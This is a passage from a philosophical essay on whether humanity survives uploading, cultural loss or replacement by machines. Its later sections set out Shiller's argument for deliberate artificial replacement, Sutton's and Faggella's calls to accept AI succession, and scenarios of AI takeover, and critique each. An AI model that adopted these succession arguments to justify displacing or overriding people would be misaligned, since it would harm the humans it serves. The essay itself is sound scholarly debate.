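Chalmers also gives an argument for scanning. If Dave can survive replacement over 100 months, he can presumably survive it over several hours, and then over minutes or seconds. Instantaneous replacement is the limit of this series. Wiley and Koene (2015), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, go further and claim that the two methods either both preserve the person or both fail to. In their view, any speed or distance at which survival stopped would be arbitrary.

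Weber disagrees, because speed matters for ordinary objects. If a garage replaces the parts of a car over twenty years, the owner still has the same car. If it discards every part and assembles the same model from new ones on the same day, she has a new car. He explains the difference by how much an object's present parts cause its next state. New parts need time to become working parts of the whole. In his toy model, an object has 100 parts and a new part takes three units of time to settle in. If one part is replaced per unit of time, three are unsettled at any moment and the other 97 help cause the object's next state. At five parts per unit, the number of settled parts falls to 85, and at ten to 70. If all 100 are replaced at once, it is zero, and no part of the old object has helped cause the new one.

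On Weber's account, the implanted population may survive if they replace their brains slowly enough, but the uploaded population probably does not. He accepts that survival would be indeterminate at some borderline speeds. Chalmers raises a more troublesome worry about comparing people with cars and ships. Whether a ship is still "the same ship" seems partly a matter of how we choose to talk, but it is hard to believe this about whether someone will wake up.

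Some proposals also aim to keep consciousness continuous without replacing individual neurons. Practical Ethics, an Oxford blog, discusses Watanabe's idea of an artificial version of the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that joins the brain's two halves. It would connect a biological hemisphere to an artificial one and merge their consciousness. The artificial hemispheres might later carry on by themselves.

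The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini, also writing in the volume by Clowes and colleagues, thinks all this has no practical importance. He allows that gradual replacement might in principle preserve a person, because each step leaves only one candidate for being that person, whereas a simulation is at best a duplicate. But he expects that the surgery would take too long and damage too much of the brain, and that nobody could build parts that matched the originals closely enough.

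### Does it have to be the same person?

Derek Parfit, whose *Reasons and Persons* (1984) shaped much of Chalmers's discussion, argued that identity isn't what matters in survival. He imagined a surgeon dividing a man's brain and successfully transplanting each half into a new body. Neither patient has a better claim to be the original man, and they can't both be him because they are two people, so he no longer exists. Yet if only one transplant had succeeded, most of us would say that he had survived, and it would be strange if a second success amounted to his death. Parfit concluded that what matters is psychological continuity, which can hold between one person and two later ones.

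On this view, Dave has most of what he should want from survival even if he is identical to neither BioDave nor DigiDave. Chalmers thinks this is the optimist's best reply to the copying problem, although it leaves the awkward question of whether DigiDave has an equal right to Dave's possessions and friends. Piccinini rejects the comparison with brain division because each patient in that case receives half of the original brain, while an upload receives only information. Someone who agrees with Parfit will ask why the tissue should matter if the memories and character are preserved.

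Chalmers leans towards optimism about scanning but would hesitate to undergo it. Schneider is more doubtful. She and Turner argue that even a conscious upload with all her memories might be somebody else. Philosophers have debated personal identity for centuries without settling it. Schneider and Turner recommend "metaphysical humility" and want regulators to make sellers of brain enhancements explain the dispute to customers, much as clinics provide counselling before genetic tests.

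### A mass upload that looks like a success

If scanning doesn't preserve persons, the uploaded population's ten-year programme kills everyone, all of them volunteers, and it could go unnoticed. Surgeons would learn that an operation was dangerous when the first patients died, but the first uploads would wake up remembering the clinic, phone their families and recommend it. Turner and Schneider point out that we can't expect a person and her conscious upload to behave differently, so we couldn't learn which theory of identity was correct from any amount of experience with uploads.

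Chalmers predicts that once people have friends who have gone through gradual uploading, the belief that it kills will come to seem "faintly ridiculous". He is probably right, but people would become just as confident that uploading is survivable even if it did kill. Competition could also spread this confidence. Schneider and Mandik describe Mandik's argument that "metaphysically daring" people, who bet that they will survive the change, could make many digital copies of themselves and so outnumber the cautious. The copies would multiply whether or not the original people had survived.

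The risk depends on which failures we count. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is an 80% chance that uploads are conscious and, if they are, a 70% chance that scanning preserves the person. The chance that people survive is then 0.8 × 0.7, or 56%. The other 44% is the chance that everyone dies, rather than the share of people who die, since the answer is presumably the same for everybody.

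That 44% includes a 20% chance that the uploads aren't conscious, in which case, on most views, nearly all the value of the future would be lost. The remaining 24% is the chance that everyone dies and conscious newcomers inherit their memories. For someone who cares about the people who were scanned, this is as bad as an asteroid killing everyone. It might not be an existential catastrophe on Greaves's definition, which concerns the expected value of the future, because the newcomers could live as well as the originals would have. Animalists don't need the calculation, since on their view the programme kills everyone whatever the uploads are like.

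## Survival of human abilities, culture and institutions

If scanning kills everyone who goes through it, the conscious newcomers inherit people's memories along with their languages, sciences and parliaments. Some people would see no great loss in this, because they care about what human beings can do and what they have built together. On this view, humanity survives as long as those abilities and achievements do, so it could end while billions of people were still alive and might continue after the last of them had died.

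### Three ways for humanity to end with people still alive

The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns begins *‘Humanity’*, a paper for the journal *The Monist*, with the dictionary definition of humanity as all living human beings. She doubts that most people hold this view when pressed, and describes three imagined cases to show why.

In Last Man Standing, a catastrophe kills nearly everyone. The survivors, perhaps one man and one woman, can feed themselves and have children but can't rebuild the population. The species isn't extinct, yet Finneron-Burns thinks humanity is over. A classical total utilitarian, who adds up the well-being in every life, would prefer a few happy survivors to none. But Finneron-Burns suspects most of us would ask what the point was, and that people who work on existential risk would not be reassured that a few happy people had survived.

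In the Stupid Virus thought experiment, an infection spreads across the Earth and removes people's ability to reason. They are still *Homo sapiens*, but they have no complex language, art or science. In a variant, people depend on technology so heavily that they lose their intelligence. Finneron-Burns uses the case to argue that humanity includes at least some of what humans can do and have achieved. She cites Parfit's description of people who care less about the sum of happiness than about the sciences, the arts and progress towards a just world. If such people object to extinction because it would prevent further achievements of these kinds, they have no reason to prefer the virus, which would also prevent those achievements.

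In Hell on Earth, every human life is wretched, perhaps because of a ruined climate or a totalitarian world government. Finneron-Burns suspects that most people would say humanity had not survived this either, because nobody would be flourishing.

She concludes that humanity consists of human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing. By this definition, humanity ends in all three cases. It also ends in a world of uploads or conscious AIs, even if the machines can do everything that humans can, and she considers such a world no better than human extinction. Since most of her argument concerns what humans can do, she needs a separate reason to include their bodies. She finds one in Bernard Williams's idea that it can matter to us, if not to the universe, that our own kind does these things.

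Under her definition, the good of humanity can also conflict with the good of the people in it. Deep cuts in carbon emissions, for example, might extend humanity's future while making present lives worse. She isn't sure whether humanity's survival would justify cuts deep enough to cause real suffering.

### When what we value is gone

Finneron-Burns distinguishes what constitutes humanity from what gives it value. Similarly, a wedding ring is made of gold but gets most of its value from the marriage. After a bitter divorce, the ring still exists, though it may be worth very little to its owner.

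Finneron-Burns finds the distinction blurred in Johann Frick's *On the survival of humanity* (2017), which considers the idea that we should sustain humanity because it has final value, meaning value for its own sake. She quotes him as wanting humanity to survive "in a flourishing state" and not merely continue existing. She points out that this could mean either that humanity ends when it stops flourishing or that it continues without its value.

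Her own definition makes flourishing part of what humanity is. But as the ring shows, something can lose what we valued about it and still exist. A useful test is to consider what someone with very different values would say, such as a pessimist who regards human reason as a curse. She could agree that the Stupid Virus had ended something, and might even celebrate, so reason may well be part of what humanity is, whether or not it is good. In Hell on Earth, however, people still reason, argue and bury their dead. Only the goodness of their lives has gone, and since the pessimist never thought their lives were good, she has no reason to say that humanity has ended.

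Last Man Standing is harder to classify. The couple can reason, and they may be fond of each other and quite happy. They have lost nearly all prospect of a wider human future, which is a good reason to say humanity is almost over but a weaker reason to say it has already ended.

Merging survival with value causes several problems. Someone has to exist to be badly off, so if humanity no longer exists in Hell on Earth, we can't say that it is suffering there. And if the world government fell after thirty years and life improved, humanity would, on this view, have come back from extinction, even though many of the same people had been alive the whole time.

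If we count Hell on Earth, where everyone is miserable, as the end of humanity, then killing everyone there would not end humanity, because it would already have ended. Finneron-Burns allows that extinction might be preferable in such a world. Perhaps it would be, but that should depend on how bad the lives are and whether they could improve, and a definition can't determine either. This definition would also make forecasts less useful. A 10% chance that "humanity ends this century" would combine the chance that everyone dies with the chance that everyone is miserable, and preventing these may take quite different policies.

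Finneron-Burns could reply that people who worry about extinction want to avoid all three of her cases, and that a definition should reflect this. But the term "existential catastrophe" already covers permanent losses that people survive. Bostrom can still say, as she notes, that a small population eking out a miserable existence would be an existential catastrophe, and he doesn't have to add that humanity is gone.

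### What each generation has to pass on

People could keep all their abilities and still lose their culture. Frick imagines that each generation of humans starts from scratch, not knowing that the previous one ever lived. Their brains are as good as ours, and they may be happy. Frick says that the species survives but "a lot of what we mean by 'humanity' is lost".

We can see what these people lack by imagining that we give it back one piece at a time. A library would be little use if they couldn't read it. Nobody can yet read the many inscriptions in Linear A, a script from ancient Crete. A language would help much more, because a child who learns one also learns its words for numbers, relatives and promises. Practices such as setting a broken bone or running a fair meeting are harder to write down, and people usually learn them from someone who already knows how. With a language and a stock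 of practices, each generation could live much as the last one did, but wouldn't know it was doing so. Its members would also need to know something of their past to deliberately take up work that others had left unfinished.

Jonathan Knutzen's *Unfinished Business* (2023) argues that such work is one reason why extinction would be bad. He compares it to a relay race lasting several lifetimes, in which early runners never see the finish but share in the win if their team succeeds. His main example is science, which has a goal, the systematic understanding of nature, that people can approach even if they never reach it. Art has no such goal, so it makes sense to want it to continue but not to want it finished. After seeing the cave paintings at Lascaux, Picasso reportedly said that we had learned nothing in twelve thousand years. Each of Frick's generations could paint as well as the last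 and could begin science, but none would take science further than people can in one lifetime.

Knutzen thinks this progress matters separately from welfare. He imagines a choice between a longer future with little cultural development and a shorter one in which humanity reaches its full cultural potential. People are equally well off on average in both, so the longer future contains more total welfare. He finds the shorter one more meaningful and thinks this gives us at least some reason to choose it, but he leaves open how much weight that reason has.

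In *Human Extinction and AI*, Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) suggest that if humanity faced extinction, we should try to pass on what is best in us to artificial "heirs". They think these heirs should at least be conscious or rational. But they see some value even in heirs without conscious experience, which could preserve human knowledge and skills for any extraterrestrials who later came to Earth.

That may be a good reason to build an archive, but an archive hardly counts as a surviving culture if nobody is speaking the languages or doing the science. It preserves only the chance of a revival. In the Middle Ages, scholars in Italy began to teach from the *Digest*, a sixth-century compilation of Roman law that western Europe had neglected for hundreds of years. It went on to shape the law of much of the continent, though the Roman courts did not come back. An existential catastrophe requires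 a permanent loss, so a good archive could turn what would have been a catastrophe into a long interruption if somebody eventually opened it and began to live by some of what they found.

### The Crow after the buffalo

A culture can also end while its people and their memories survive. Jonathan Lear's *Radical Hope* (2006) discusses the Crow, a people of the western United States who lived by hunting buffalo until they had to move onto a reservation near the end of the nineteenth century. Many of them survived, but their chief, Plenty Coups, said decades later that when the buffalo went away his people's hearts fell to the ground, and that "after this nothing happened."

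In *A Different Kind of Courage*, a review of Lear's book, the philosopher Charles Taylor (2007) explains why Lear took these words almost literally. A Crow warrior won honour by "counting coups". One way was to plant a stick in the ground in front of an enemy and hold that line or die. A warrior could fail at this in wartime, but on the reservation, where tribes no longer fought each other, he couldn't even try. Anyone could still push a stick into the ground, but nothing would count as counting coups. Lear draws the same distinction with ordering a buffalo burger. After the last buffalo has died, a customer can still place the order, though the restaurant can't fill it. Once restaurants have ceased to exist, nothing a hungry person says counts as an order.

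The loss affected every part of Crow life because the parts were so closely connected. Girls as well as boys took their names from a famous man's exploit, and much of Crow prayer concerned war. Taylor contrasts this with a violinist today who wakes up to find that classical concerts no longer exist. She would lose a great deal, but she might still have a marriage, a church and another way to earn a living.

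In *Comments on Jonathan Lear's Radical Hope*, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (2009) complains that Lear wavers between a way of life becoming impossible and its becoming unintelligible. A widower can't have his old life back but understands perfectly why he wants it, whereas a man who has fallen out of love can't see what he ever saw in the woman he loved. Lear's restaurant customer can still miss restaurants. Her old habit would become unintelligible only if she became a crusading vegetarian who couldn't imagine why anyone would order a buffalo burger. If Dreyfus is right, mourning is a poor guide to how much of a culture has gone, because people mourn a life that has become impossible, but their grandchildren won't miss it if they find it unintelligible.

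Crow culture may not have ended, although Plenty Coups's words suggest that it did. As a boy, he had followed the custom of going into the wilderness to seek a dream. He dreamed that the old life would end and that the Crow should be like the chickadee, a bird they associated with listening and learning from others. Because of this dream, he led them into farming. He urged young people to go to university, and the delegations he took to Washington helped the Crow keep large territories. Lear calls his hope "radical" because he hoped for a good that the Crow did not yet have the concepts to describe.

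In the University of Notre Dame's *Radical Hope Retrospective*, an interview with Lear, he says that about a century later Nina Sanders became the first Crow curator of an exhibition at the Field Museum in Chicago, after a year of arguments over how to design it and who would decide. At the celebration, a tribal leader told her that she had counted coups that day. Lear thinks Plenty Coups could never have foreseen this use of the phrase but would have understood it at once. Even so, the Crow may not feel secure. When Lear first spoke at their college, elders asked him how the Jews, his own people, had survived. They weren't sure that the Crow would still be there in fifty years.

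### How institutions outlast their members

Finneron-Burns notes that people often speak of humanity as if it were a corporate body, separate from its members. Ord's phrase "our potential" presumably includes her, although she expects to make no scientific discoveries and doesn't sing well enough to perform at the Royal Opera House. She also compares humanity to a forest. We can cherish a forest without wanting more forests, but trees die, so keeping the forest means planting new trees.

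Institutions persist in much the same way. Nobody who worked at the Bank of England in 1900 works there now, but it is the same bank because new staff joined old staff, each governor took over from the last, and changes to the rules went through the procedures that existed at the time. But lawyers generally regard a state as the same state, with the same treaties, even after a revolution in which the new government broke the rules to take power.

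A worldwide collapse could end nearly every institution and still leave people alive. *Long-term trajectories of human civilization* (2019), by Seth Baum and colleagues, describes four paths civilization might take over the long term. It might stay roughly as it is, suffer a catastrophe, change radically through technology or expand into space. If people survive a catastrophe, civilization's later path depends largely on whether they recover.

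A definition of human survival should require that people keep the ability to form institutions, not that any existing institutions continue. Suppose a collapse destroys every institution, and the survivors' descendants rebuild cities, courts and laboratories a thousand years later. If survival required an unbroken line of institutions, humanity would have died in the collapse, and the people in the new cities would belong to a second humanity. It seems more natural to say that humanity survived a terrible thousand years.

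If the collapse is irreversible, a million people might farm and fish for as long as the species lasts, without ever being able to build another city. They would still have families, songs and village councils. If humanity had ended in their case, it also did not exist for most of the species' roughly 300,000 years, when people lived in small bands of hunters and gatherers. Knutzen is interested in progress but declines to say that such lives are less valuable than ours. The farmers would, however, have lost humanity's long-term potential, which is an existential catastrophe by Ord's definition.

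### Courts, markets and universities without people

Collapse removes institutions and leaves people. Machines make the opposite possible, because institutions could keep running after people had stopped taking part in them.

In a hypothetical commercial court, lawyers and judges first use software to draft their documents. Parliament then lets a program decide small cases when both sides agree to it, and later lets programs decide all cases. Eventually, none of the companies that come before the court has human staff, customers or owners. The court still follows its precedents and keeps its records, and every change to its rules was lawful. If this kind of continuity is how the Bank of England survived, then the court has survived too.

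Lear's account of the Crow suggests a reason for doubt. A verdict settles a dispute because those involved accept that it does, and not just because a document contains the right words. Software could produce the same documents without humans, but whether any of them is a verdict depends on what the machines are like. Conscious machines with plans of their own might quarrel and need a court as much as we do. If the machines understand nothing and want nothing, their judgments seem to settle nothing, much as pushing a stick into the ground on a reservation no longer counts as planting a coup-stick.

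Markets exist to get goods to those who want them. Programs could keep trading grain after everyone who ate it had died, but it is hard to see what purpose this would serve unless the machines had some use for grain. Research in a university without people might be more successful than ever. But because the goal of science is understanding, the machines would be carrying on the work only if they understood their theories.

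Even if an institution has clearly survived, humanity may not have. The same trust can keep paying for the upkeep of a family's graves after the family has died out, but nobody would call the trust the family. Someone who thinks of humanity as an institution could reply that humanity was always more like the trust, with members who came and went under rules that outlived them. But this reply requires counting the machines as members, which Finneron-Burns would not do.

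The number of people who still take part in an institution is a poor measure of whether it remains human. Six members of a parliament who argue over every line of a bill may do more to keep the institution human than six hundred who approve whatever a program drafts. Whether the six also steer the parliament is a separate question about human control.

### When reform looks like the end of the world

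All cultures change, so anyone who defines human survival as the survival of culture has to say how much change a culture can survive. If the standard is culture as it is today, every major reform is a small step towards the end of humanity. The defeat of the Confederacy in the American Civil War ended slavery, which many white Southerners regarded as essential to their way of life. Few of us would call the end of slavery a loss to humanity. Successful reforms often not only end a practice but also make it unintelligible in Dreyfus's sense. Medieval courts sometimes tested an accused person by making him carry a hot iron and then checking how his hand healed. Modern judges would not know how to take this test seriously, and we don't regard that as a loss.

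Knutzen sees a related problem in the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's explanation of why extinction would be bad. According to Scheffler, we are attached to a form of life with a particular history and want the things we value in it to last. Knutzen objects that this explanation gives us no reason to want culture to develop rather than stay the same forever. His own emphasis on progress avoids this problem, but people disagree about what progress is, and some may see a change as decline when others welcome it.

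A better reply is to make persistence depend on how a culture changes. A culture survives as long as the people who live by it are the ones who change it, drawing on what they inherited. This condition allows for the end of slavery and for Sanders's exhibition. It excludes Frick's generations, who inherit nothing, and the victims of the Stupid Virus, who can no longer change anything on purpose.

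The history of the Crow shows that this condition needs some latitude. The loss of the buffalo and pressure from the United States left them little alternative to giving up hunting, but they could choose how to respond. If the process has to be free at every step, then Crow culture ended on the reservation, and many other cultures that have lived through conquest ended too. If the process can include a response to force, we need to say how much of the response has to come from the people themselves, and there may be no exact answer.

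People can also lose their role in their own culture through a voluntary process. They might hand research over to machines because the machines are better at it, then administration, then law. Each step could be popular, and they would have chosen it themselves, but by the end they would have nothing important left to change.

The dependent population may have arrived in this way. Its members have human bodies and live well, so whether they meet Finneron-Burns's definition depends on what they do. If they write novels, teach their children and argue about ethics, she could say that humanity survives. If comfort has dulled them until they can't, it has had the same effect as the Stupid Virus. Even in the better version, they take part in only some of the changes that keep a culture alive. They still change their own songs, recipes and religions, which is more than the Crow had immediately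 after the buffalo went, but science, law and government now develop without them. In Knutzen's relay race, they have become spectators. They may still be glad to see the race go on, and Knutzen thinks this is a perfectly sensible thing to care about.

The heirs' world has no human bodies, so by Finneron-Burns's definition humanity has ended. But its inhabitants learned human languages and history, take part in science and art, and change what they inherited through their own efforts. If machines can be participants, the heirs continue human culture more fully than the dependent population does. Someone who defines humanity by its culture would then have to say that more of humanity survives in a world with no human beings than in one with billions of contented people. They can soften this by adding that survival isn't all that matters, and that the happiness of billions counts for a great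 deal. Or they can insist that the participants be human, but then they must explain why it matters who carries the culture on.

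## Counting machine successors as humanity

Some philosophers think it matters little who carries on the culture. They define "humanity" broadly enough to include many kinds of successors, so machines could count as humanity. Others go further and argue that people should make way for machines once machines can live better lives than we do. Someone can accept the broad definition and still reject this proposal, just as parents can see their children as the family's future without wanting to die early for their sake.

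### Who counts under the broad definitions

In *The Precipice*, Ord says that if we give rise to new kinds of moral agents, "humanity" in his definition of existential risk should include them. He singles out humans because, as far as we know, only they respond to moral reasons and arguments. If humans disappeared and left nothing similar behind, nobody we know of would be trying to make the universe better. So a machine would count as part of humanity if it came from us and could, for example, understand why it should keep a promise and act accordingly.

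Greaves and William MacAskill use a different test in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021). They use "human" for *Homo sapiens* and for any descendants with "at least comparable moral status", even non-biological ones. A being has moral status if its interests count for its own sake. A baby has moral status but can't follow a moral argument. A machine that could suffer and feel enjoyment but couldn't think about right and wrong might therefore count as human under their test but not under Ord's.

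In her paper on existential catastrophe, Greaves drops even the requirement of descent. Her extinction-based definition covers any intelligent, sentient life from Earth, so she says that replacement by artificial intelligence or by a mutated competitor species need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, provided the replacements were intelligent and sentient. If crows had evolved to be as intelligent and sentient as people, Ord's clause wouldn't cover them because we did nothing to bring them about, but under Greaves's definition their survival would be enough to prevent an existential catastrophe of this kind.

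In a footnote to the same paper, Greaves goes further. She thinks that even an AI with no feelings taking over and humanity dying out need not be an existential catastrophe, if the AI went on to create large numbers of other beings with good lives. Fundamentally, she wants such beings to exist throughout the long future. This is reasonable, but it is no longer really a view about survival, since it doesn't require any particular thing to continue.

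### Terminal, final and normative extinction

Torres (2025), in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, points out that of two people who say they oppose human extinction, one may want to preserve *Homo sapiens* while the other hopes a superior species will replace it. If "human" is defined broadly enough to include such a successor, our species could disappear forever without human extinction having occurred.

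Torres's book *Human Extinction* (2023) offers terms that avoid the confusion:

- Terminal extinction: *Homo sapiens* disappears completely and forever.
- Final extinction: *Homo sapiens* disappears forever and leaves no successors.
- Normative extinction: we leave successors, but they lack something essential.

Terminal extinction is permanent biological extinction. If everyone died and a machine later grew new people from frozen embryos, the species would have gone extinct biologically but not terminally. To identify a normative extinction, we have to decide what is essential, and people will disagree about that.

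*Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), a post by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten, tells two stories that show how much machine successors could differ. In the pessimistic one, an unconscious AI kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips. It studies physics only to make paperclips more efficiently, and it has no art or philosophy. Nearly everyone would call this a normative extinction, if they were willing to call the AI a successor at all. In the optimistic story, robots and cyborgs settle the galaxy while ordinary humans stay on Earth or die out. The robots have political squabbles and put up monuments to great robots of the past. They also make art, though it might baffle us as *Ulysses* would baffle a caveman. If the humans die out, their extinction is terminal but not final, and it is far from obvious that anything essential is missing.

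### Shiller's argument for replacement

The philosopher Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), argues that we should bring about a terminal extinction on purpose. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. How much a life is worth doesn't depend on the species of the one who lives it, or on whether that being is made of cells or silicon.
2. We will be able to create artificial beings whose lives are much better than ours.
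3. Land, energy and materials are limited, and they would do more good supporting these beings than supporting humans.
4. If a modest sacrifice on our part would make future lives much better, we should make it, even if different beings would then exist.
5. So we should let humanity die out and devote the resources to artificial beings.

Shiller rules out force and suicide. He imagines each human generation being much smaller than the last, or people having artificial children instead of biological ones. He says this would be "the good and decent thing for us to do as a species", but doesn't call it a duty.

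To support the claim that artificial lives could be better, he points out that evolution shaped our bodies to survive and reproduce, and our happiness was incidental. We age, fall ill, want things we can't have, and are often cruel to one another. A designer could leave these faults out. If a good life needs some obstacles, as many people think, the designer could include the right amount. Our current lifespan and susceptibility to cancer are very unlikely to be ideal.

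Shiller argues that creating artificial beings from scratch would probably be easier than improving people, whose bodies nobody designed for repair, and that even perfect humans would need a lot of food and space. He tells those who value humans for adding variety to the world that artificial beings could vary much more than we do. He would also allow a token number of humans to live on in small communities. They could end up much like the ten thousand people whom machines keep safe in the reserve.

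Shiller's argument, if it works, also applies to other animals. In a footnote he says it is about as plausible that we should eradicate all animal life on Earth and use the resources for artificial beings, since many wild animals lead desperate lives. Some readers will take this as a reason to reject a premise. Shiller accepts that readers can take his whole argument the same way, and asks them to say which premise they reject.

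He calls his proposal the extinction of the human race. It probably wouldn't be human extinction under Ord's definition, or the one used by Greaves and MacAskill, because the artificial beings would count as human.

### Uncertainty about machine consciousness

The easiest premise to reject is that we will be able to create better lives. If the artificial beings aren't conscious, then on most views their lives aren't good for them, and we will have given up everything for nothing. Alexander worries that consciousness may accompany only a few of the useful ways to process information, so very capable machines might lack it. Shiller thinks it very reasonable to say that we could never know whether we had created a conscious mind.

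Doubt about whether machines would be conscious doesn't by itself defeat the argument for replacing humanity if we simply maximize expected value. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a human future is worth 100, and an artificial one is worth 500 if the machines are conscious and 0 if they aren't. Replacement then has the higher expected value whenever the chance of consciousness is above 20%. At 30%, its expected value is 150 (0.3 × 500), so we would choose to replace ourselves even though we thought this would probably leave the universe without any experience.

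Waiting might be better. If research could first settle whether the machines would be conscious, we could replace ourselves only if they would be, and otherwise carry on. The expected value would be 0.3 × 500 + 0.7 × 100, or 220, minus whatever value we lost by delaying. But if we can never tell a conscious machine from a convincing imitation, waiting gains us nothing, and people who dislike gambling with all the value in the world will want a reason for caution other than expected value.

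Shiller has a fair reply to people whose only objection to replacing humanity with machines is that the machines might not be conscious. They haven't said what would be wrong with replacement if the machines were conscious, and a better understanding of minds could leave them with no objection.

### The people who are replaced

Alexander imagines an alien fleet coming to kill us and take the Earth. The aliens are more advanced than we are, and they are conscious individuals with hopes and dreams. He thinks almost anyone would still side with the humans, because people have rights to life, liberty and property. He adds that if the aliens want to kill us, they aren't as superior as they think. He would be most willing to accept replacement by AIs that didn't want to replace us by force.

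Shiller's plan involves no killing, but it is hard to see how it could succeed without force. If one person in a thousand refused to take part, more than eight million people would be left, and they could go on having children. Shiller thinks a right to reproductive autonomy may entitle them to do so. Humanity would then shrink but probably not die out, unless someone eventually stopped them.

Those who do take part may also sacrifice more than he assumes. He points out that the last humans need not be lonely, since they would have each other and their artificial progeny for company. But many people badly want children and grandchildren of their own. If giving them up is a great sacrifice, the fourth premise doesn't apply, because it concerns only benefits we can provide with comparatively little sacrifice.

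Another objection is that keeping the planet for ourselves would leave no one worse off, since the artificial beings would never exist. Shiller answers with an example about climate change. Continuing to burn fossil fuels affects who meets whom, and so eventually who is born. The people who later suffer from the heat wouldn't have existed under a cleaner policy. If their lives are worth living, burning the fuels hasn't made any of them worse off, yet most of us think that it wrongs them or is at least a bad choice. So we seem to have reasons to care about how well future people live, whoever they turn out to be. He sees no good way to count the reasons against making the future worse while ignoring the reasons for making it better. Most large policies make the future better in some ways and worse in others, and if only the harms counted, we could hardly justify any of them.

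This part of the argument seems weaker to me than the example. We might owe a decent life to whoever comes to exist without having to choose the population with the best possible lives. A couple who can expect to have a happy child do nothing wrong by having that child instead of following a plan that would bring an even happier stranger into existence. On this view, the climate policy is wrong if it leaves people below a decent standard, good effects on future people can offset bad ones, and we still aren't required to disappear.

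### Williams on loyalty to our own kind

Critics of the first premise deny that a preference for humans is a mere bias. The best-known defence of this preference is Bernard Williams's essay "The Human Prejudice", published in 2006, after his death. Williams thinks the universe has no point of view from which anything matters, humans included. He argues that when we judge what is worth protecting, we do so as human beings. If someone asks why we should rescue a stranger, "she's a human being" is already a good reason.

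Some philosophers call this preference for humans speciesism and compare it to racism. Williams thinks the comparison fails. Racists have usually felt the need to support their attitude with claims about the intelligence or character of other races, and these claims are false. People who save a human before an animal don't generally rely on any such claim.

Williams also imagines visitors from another planet, though his are much nicer than Alexander's. They are benevolent and fair-minded, understand us well, and conclude that things will never go well in our part of the universe until they remove us. They might even be right by some impartial standard. He thinks we could still refuse to go along with them, and that the natural question to ask a human who helped them would be which side he was on.

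A defender of replacement can reply that this question has a bad history. People have asked it of those who refused to hate a wartime enemy and of white people who supported civil rights. Shiller similarly groups our attachment to our own existence with well-known biases in favour of our own sex, subculture or race. Loyalty also has limits, in that a mother may save her own child before someone else's but may not burn down the neighbours' house to improve her child's view.

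I think loyalty to humanity is better at justifying our choice to continue existing than at showing that the world is better with us in it. Refusing to disappear is quite different from harming others, especially when those others don't exist yet. Once conscious machines exist, they will have claims of their own, and loyalty to humans won't justify treating them however we like. It may also be unclear whom that loyalty covers. People feel loyal to adopted children, and a family that raised a conscious machine might feel the same about it.

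### Attachment to what already exists

Even if all of Shiller's premises about well-being are true, we might want to keep what we have. In *Why Worry About Future Generations?* (2018), Scheffler argues that we want the things we value to last, and this counts against replacement as well as extinction. A man who loves his village church doesn't want the council to demolish it and build a slightly more beautiful one, because he values that particular church and not just its beauty. Someone who values human friendships, jokes and songs in this way has a reason to want them to continue, even if better ones would replace them.

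One reply is that machines could satisfy much of this attachment. In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, the philosopher John Danaher argues that creating such offspring could make our own lives more meaningful, partly because they could provide a "collective afterlife" of human-like lives that go on after we die. Scheffler had used this idea to explain why so much of what we do now would seem pointless if nobody came after us. A mathematician could be happy for machines to carry on her work, but a cancer researcher wants somebody to benefit from the cure and may be disappointed if her successors are machines that don't get cancer.

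Danaher gives a reason to create artificial offspring, but not to let humans die out. We can have both human and artificial offspring, as a family can have both biological and adopted children. The attachment objection is strongest against replacing things and weak against adding to them. It also depends on the attachments we have now. Our descendants might grow up among machines and become as attached to them as we are to one another, which would give them a Scheffler-style reason to keep the machines.

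### What would make a successor ours?

People have different reasons for regarding a possible successor as ours. It might descend from us because we built it or brought it up. It might share our values. Or we might have handed the world over to it legitimately, which at least requires that people understood what they were agreeing to and could have refused.

Being descended from humans isn't enough to make a machine count as humanity. A company might build Alexander's paperclip maker and lose control of it, and everyone might die. The machine would come from us, as our children do, but only someone with a very strange view of survival would say that humanity had survived in it.

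Shared values aren't enough either. If a pandemic emptied the Earth and aliens who sang at funerals and argued about justice settled it, we might be glad that someone was there, but they wouldn't be us. Even descent and shared values together don't rule out a terrible transition. Machines trained on human literature could be witty, curious and kind to each other, as many human conquerors have been, and still take the planet by force.

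A legitimate handover can also end awfully, with nothing left of what people hoped to pass on. After a long and honest debate, people might vote to give power to a machine that cares about art and children. The machine keeps its promises for a thousand years, but its interests gradually change until it cares only about prime numbers.

The legitimacy of a succession seems to bear on whether humans were wronged, not on whether humanity survives. A firm can lawfully sell everything it owns to another firm and still cease to exist. Anyone who says that humanity lives on in its machine successors has to rely mainly on their descent from humans and likeness to them. Legitimacy can be added as a separate condition for accepting a succession.

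### Who wants AI to succeed us

The idea that machines will be our children dates back at least to 1988, when the roboticist Hans Moravec published *Mind Children*. The economist Robin Hanson has argued that AIs would be our descendants because we make them and they learn from our culture. He thinks much of the fear of AI is a fear of any future whose inhabitants are very different from us. Our distant ancestors might have been horrified by us too, but we don't wish they had prevented us from existing.

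Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes the computer scientist Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (the training of machines by reward), as saying that "succession to AI is inevitable" and that we should not resist it. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton gave a four-step argument: no single authority speaks for humanity or can decide how the world is run; researchers will work out how intelligence works; they won't stop at the human level; and over time the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power. He added that the successors might be augmented humans, and that it is up to us whether to see AIs as offspring to be proud of or as strangers to fear.

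Each of Sutton's steps is a prediction, so together they can't show that succession would be good. People could also change the first by agreeing on limits. Sutton's advice not to resist needs a further claim about the successors' value, which Shiller's argument or Hanson's could supply.

In September 2025 the AI market researcher Dan Faggella held an invitation-only symposium in New York about creating a "worthy successor", an AI so impressive that we would want it to replace us. According to Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended. Faggella asked whether we should "tie all of our moral aspirations eternally to 23 chromosomes". He described consciousness as a flame and humanity as the torch that carries it for now, and suggested that AI might carry it further. He thinks a successor's worth depends on the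 experience and value it can spread, and hardly at all on whether it resembles us.

Brad Carson, a former congressman, disagreed and told the room that he wanted AI to remain a tool. Vox also describes guests who hoped to merge with machines, and a researcher at a major AI company who was content for humans not to survive because he thought the human spirit would live on in AIs, which learn from human text. This is a very weak form of descent, since a library also contains human text and we wouldn't count its survival as our own.

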